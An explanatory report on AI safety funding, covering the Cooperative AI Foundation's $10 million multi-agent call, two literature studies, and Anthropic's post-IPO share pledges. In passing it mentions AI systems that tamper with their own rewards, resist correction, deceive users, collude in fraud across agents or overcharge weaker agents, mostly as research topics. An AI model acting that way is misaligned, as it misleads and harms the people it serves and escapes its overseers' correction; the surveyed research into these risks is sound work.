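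Companies' spending on safety is harder to measure because the same research can make a model both safer and easier to sell. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) gives this as the reason the company keeps its safety and interpretability research in-house. Arb Research estimated that more than 500 people work on adjusting models' behaviour through training, mostly at companies. If 400 of them are at companies and each costs $1 million a year, the companies spend roughly $400 million a year before computing costs, which is more than Coefficient committed in 2025. MacAskill said some companies offer $1 million, so the average may be lower. Much of this work also makes chatbots follow instructions, which the companies would pay for even if nobody feared a catastrophe.

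Public money is also hard to compare with foundation grants. The British government set aside £100 million in 2023 for the taskforce that became its AI Security Institute. Part of the institute's budget pays its own researchers to test companies' models, which is more like a company's payroll than a foundation's grants. The institute also advises ministers, so its choice of tests matters in ways that its budget doesn't measure.

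Many organisations now draw on several of these sources. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that studies weaknesses in advanced AI systems, secured more than $30 million in commitments in 2025 and planned to double its staff of 15 researchers. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) names five main backers and argues that having several protects the group's independence. But three of the five have close ties to the movement's donors: Coefficient itself, Jaan Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund, and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which Open Philanthropy helped to launch. The other two are the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences and a fund backed by the AI industry. FAR.AI could probably survive losing any one backer, but a change of mind among effective altruists might affect three at once.

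### A $10 million call for research on many agents

Cooperative AI had a much narrower funding base, since the Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) began with money from Macroscopic. By July 2025, CAIF had listed 15 grants totalling about $3.1 million. On 11 June 2026, it announced a fund of up to $10 million with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body that funds ambitious research. Google's charitable arm, Google.org, also supports the fund.

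Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* invites proposals in four areas. The examples here are invented.

| Research area | What the researchers would do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sandboxes and testbeds | Build realistic places to test agents | A copy of an online market where 1,000 shopping agents trade without real money |
| The science of agent networks | Study how groups gain abilities, fail or become unstable | Measuring how many agents must copy each other before prices crash |
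| Agent infrastructure | Stress-test systems for identity, reputation and commitment | Using fake reviews to give a dishonest agent a good reputation |
| Oversight and control | Monitor agents in use and limit the harm they do together | Spotting 50 agents that each carry out one step of a fraud |

Applicants could ask for up to $300,000, or for between $300,000 and $1 million, to spend over one or two years. The full $10 million would pay for ten projects at $1 million each or 33 at $300,000 each. The partners expected to choose the recipients in autumn 2026.

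Three papers inspired the call, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Fund for Multi-Agent Safety*. In one, Google DeepMind considers whether very capable AI could emerge from a network of specialised systems instead of a single powerful one. In another, ARIA argues that agents need a secure way to make contracts with each other without an intermediary. The third is the foundation's own survey of multi-agent risks. The partners also credit earlier publications, including Clifton's agenda, Critch and Krueger's paper, and a 1986 work by the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky. People close to effective altruism therefore helped define the problem, along with computer scientists who wrote long before the movement existed.

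The new partners change who makes the decisions. Schmidt Sciences runs the application process, so CAIF's staff can't simply apply their own strategy. The partners have announced only a combined funding total, so it is unclear who is paying the most and might expect the most say.

They may also change which projects look attractive. Suppose a team designs a contract that two AI agents can't break. ARIA's paper gives reasons to welcome it, since it would let strangers trade without trusting each other. CAIF would be more cautious, because the same contract could make threats binding. None of the four areas is specifically about spite or extortion, which most concern people who work on s-risks, though a study of commitment could include them.

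Google has a different interest because it sells AI agents and would benefit if other companies' agents were safe to deal with. It has less reason to want a study showing that its own agents overcharge customers when dealing with weaker agents. The university teams might do such a study anyway, but proposing it would be safer for them if a partner with nothing to sell made the final decision.

### What two studies of the literature show

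Budgets show what funders want, but researchers may use the money differently. Two studies look at the papers researchers published. Both stop before the large funding increases of 2026, so they describe the field as it was before those increases.

For their December 2025 study of safety and ethics research, Roytburg and Miller searched 102,329 conference papers for 216 keywords and had a language model check the matches. The papers they kept had 20,690 authors, but the finding that most collaborations stay within one camp is based only on the 4,564 authors with at least two papers.

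Roytburg and Miller also looked for the people who connect the two fields. If a safety researcher has written with Maria, and Maria has written with an ethics researcher, Maria links them. They found that 5% of authors lay on 88.1% of the shortest chains of co-authors between the fields, and concluded that contact between the fields depends on a few individuals.

Their own check weakens that conclusion. When they assigned the labels "safety" and "ethics" to authors at random, the top 5% still lay on 86.4% of the chains, so nearly all of the concentration arises because a few people write with many others, whatever their subject. The distance between the camps is better evidence of a divide, though it is not drastically greater than chance would produce. Only 16.9% of safety and ethics researchers could reach each other in five steps, compared with 21.5% when the labels were random.

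In the other study, *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) examined what safety researchers work on. They searched two databases of mostly peer-reviewed research for papers that combined terms for AI with words such as "safe", "robust" and "align". They found 2,666 papers and added 117 by following references from 11 influential papers. After screening, they kept 383 and sorted them by the type of risk each addressed.

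The largest of their eight groups dealt with noise and outliers. A program that reads X-rays, for example, may fail because somebody mislabelled some of the images it learned from. The next largest covered poor monitoring, including the difficulty of seeing how a system reaches its decisions. Undesirable behaviour came last. That group included papers on systems that tamper with their own rewards or resist correction, and the few papers that discussed extinction directly. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety belongs with the older engineering work that made aircraft and medicines safer, and that people can contribute to it without accepting that its purpose is to reduce existential risk.

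This shows that the field did not come entirely out of effective altruism. It is weaker evidence about the movement's influence, because the search left out LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and most preprints, where the movement's researchers often publish. A search for "robust" will also find papers by engineers who never thought of themselves as working on AI safety. The search ended on 1 November 2023, before much of the recent growth in safety research.

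Authorship and topic data can show who works together and what they publish, but not why. A student might study how models deceive their users because of a Coefficient grant, a professor's talk or a strange answer from a chatbot, and the resulting papers could be identical.

Researchers could learn more from changes over time by comparing topics. Suppose a donor triples its funding for one topic and papers on it rise from 20 to 60 a year, while papers on a similar topic that the donor ignored rise from 100 to 200. If papers on the first topic would also have doubled without the extra money, to 40, then the money led to about 20 more a year. Coefficient's sudden growth makes such a comparison possible from about 2027, but it will be hard to find two topics that advances in AI would have affected equally.

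### How much have Anthropic's founders and staff promised?

Anthropic sold shares to the public at $83 each in November 2026, and trading began on the 19th. The price fell as low as $73.85 on the 25th. It had recovered to $121.04 by the close on 3 December, according to UA.News' *Anthropic shares rise 8% after volatile Nasdaq debut*. Because the pledges are in shares, the number of shares pledged is a better starting point than any headline total.

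The promised money has four parts. Canelakes (2026) reports in *'Voluntary, revocable'* that the company has put 846.8 million shares, or 5% of the total when it made the calculation, into its own Public Benefit Fund. Employees have pledged shares that TechCrunch valued at about $23 billion when the share price was roughly $95, which implies about 242 million shares. The company has set aside more than 550 million shares to match those pledges, according to UA.News' *Anthropic IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*. The seven founders have pledged 80% of their holdings. Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, puts those holdings at about 1.69 billion shares, so the pledge covers about 1.35 billion.

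| Part | Shares | Value at $83 | Value at $121.04 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public Benefit Fund | 847 million | $70 billion | $102 billion |
| Employees' pledges | 242 million | $20 billion | $29 billion |
| Company's match | 550 million | $46 billion | $67 billion |
| Founders' pledge | 1,352 million | $112 billion | $164 billion |
| Total | 2,991 million | $248 billion | $362 billion |

These shares make up nearly 18% of the company, close to the "roughly 20 percent" for the public good that Anthropic announced in October, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic commits 5 percent of its stock*. The employees' figure is the least certain because it is based on an outside estimate.

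Older estimates of the founders' pledge are now far too low. Early in 2026, Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* valued it at $37.8 billion, based on a company valuation of $380 billion. By 3 December, Anthropic's market value was about $1.63 trillion, according to CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades*. That is 4.3 times the earlier valuation, and multiplying the old estimate by 4.3 gives $162 billion, nearly the same as the figure from the share count. The founders' share of the company has therefore hardly changed, and almost all of the increase comes from the share price.

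Anthropic's board may also add another 2% of the company to the fund for every 50% rise in the company's value. If the starting point is the $83 offer price, as TechCrunch reported, the first threshold is $124.50. The shares last traded at $126.00 on 4 December, according to MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Shares Climb 4.1%*. A further 2% would be worth about $42 billion at the threshold, but the board has discretion, and Anthropic has not yet published details of how it will judge the milestones.

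### When and where might the money go?

Little of it can move quickly. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, and the founders may have to wait until November for some of theirs. Employees can also put shares into donor-advised funds, which give donors an immediate tax deduction but set no deadline for passing the money to a charity. The Public Benefit Fund has no announced timetable.

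The founders' pledge is the largest part and the least secure. Anthropic's prospectus calls it voluntary and revocable. Stock (2026), in *Effective Altruism’s big payday*, doubts that everyone at the company will follow through, because people who reason about the greatest good can persuade themselves that a luxury serves it. She also cites a former employee who was asked at his job interview whether he would give two-thirds of his shares to charity, and wasn't sure whether the offer depended on his answer. Someone who makes a promise in those circumstances may feel less bound by it once they are rich and free to leave. The founders have at least removed one reason to delay giving, because according to Sataua, they can each give away 98% of their shares and still take part in the joint vote that controls 50.1% of the voting power on most shareholder matters.

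Anthropic's first gifts don't look much like effective altruism. The company has pledged $50 million for nonprofits in the San Francisco area, where early recipients included a food bank and a firefighters' toy programme. An effective altruist comparing charities around the world would be unlikely to choose these first. Anthropic has also committed $200 million to studying and addressing AI's effects on jobs, and it suggests that the Public Benefit Fund might pay money directly to groups of people.

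Anthropic's employees may choose differently. TechCrunch's interviews with staff and institutions suggested that much of the employees' money would go to AI safety and groups associated with effective altruism. Nearly 30 employees registered for one of the movement's conferences in early 2026, more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence laboratory combined. Dagens PS's *Därför leder Anthropics IPO till en boom för välgörenhet* reports that the Financial Times counted over 60 current and former employees who had pledged a tenth of their income through Giving What We Can. But the company has 5,300 employees and about half of them take part in the donation scheme, so most of the donors probably haven't signed that pledge.

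A small minority could still direct a large part of the money. Early employees are likely to hold the most shares, and Anthropic adds three shares for each one donated by longer-serving staff, but only one for each share donated by newer staff. If the added shares go to the charity the donor chose, a $1 million gift from an early employee brings that charity $4 million, while the same gift from a recent recruit brings $2 million. The movement's ties to Anthropic are strongest among the people who built the company, so the matching rule probably favours effective altruist causes.

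At the 3 December price, the employees' pledges and the match come to about $96 billion. A tenth of that, spent on AI safety over ten years, would provide $960 million a year, nearly as much as Coefficient expected to commit in 2026. A hundredth would provide $96 million a year. Even a thousandth of the total would give cooperative AI six times the $15 million that CAIF started with, though CAIF struggled to find enough suitable projects for a much smaller budget in 2024.

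### Will the movement gain influence or lose it?

The case for more influence depends on who advises the new donors. An engineer with a new fortune and $20 million to give away is unlikely to know which laboratory needs it. Coefficient runs funds that outside donors can join if they give at least $250,000 a year, and Longview offers similar help. Both have staff who know the field and are known to many potential donors. Through their advice, the movement could shape what gets studied even when the donors don't call themselves effective altruists.

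Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, expects his organisation to grow but not to play an "overwhelmingly dominant role", according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. He has an obvious reason to sound modest, since rivals and critics are watching. Still, several competing advisers would give researchers more places to apply than they had when Open Philanthropy dominated the field, as long as those advisers don't all rely on the same few experts.

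Companies and governments can both change what the field works on without a charity's agreement. Companies have the advantage in scale. Anthropic's revenue was $16.96 billion in a single quarter of 2026. If it spent 1% of that on safety research, that would be about $170 million, as much as Coefficient committed in all of 2024. Companies also decide which unreleased models outsiders can examine and how much computing power a test may use. A philanthropist can fund a study of how such models deceive people, but the researchers can't begin until the company lets them in. Governments can make testing a legal condition of selling a model.

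The movement and the companies are hard to treat as opposing sides because Anthropic's money belongs to both. Transformer reports that Karnofsky, who worked on the company's safety policy, recognised that its employees could become major donors to the nonprofits that might review its safety claims. The policy requires such reviewers to have no financial interest in Anthropic, but a reviewer who owns no shares might still hope for a donation from someone who does. Groups that want to halt AI development may also find these donors unreceptive, since a halt would reduce the value of the shares the donors are giving away.

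The movement seems likely to gain influence over research done outside companies, while companies and governments account for a growing share of all safety work. It may not gain influence in cooperative AI, where Google DeepMind, Schmidt Sciences and a public agency already have a say in the largest recent funding call. New money from effective altruists would be added to money from these other funders.

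A first test will come in spring 2027, when many Anthropic employees can begin to donate. The most revealing grants will be for work that could cost the company money, such as an independent audit that might delay a new model.
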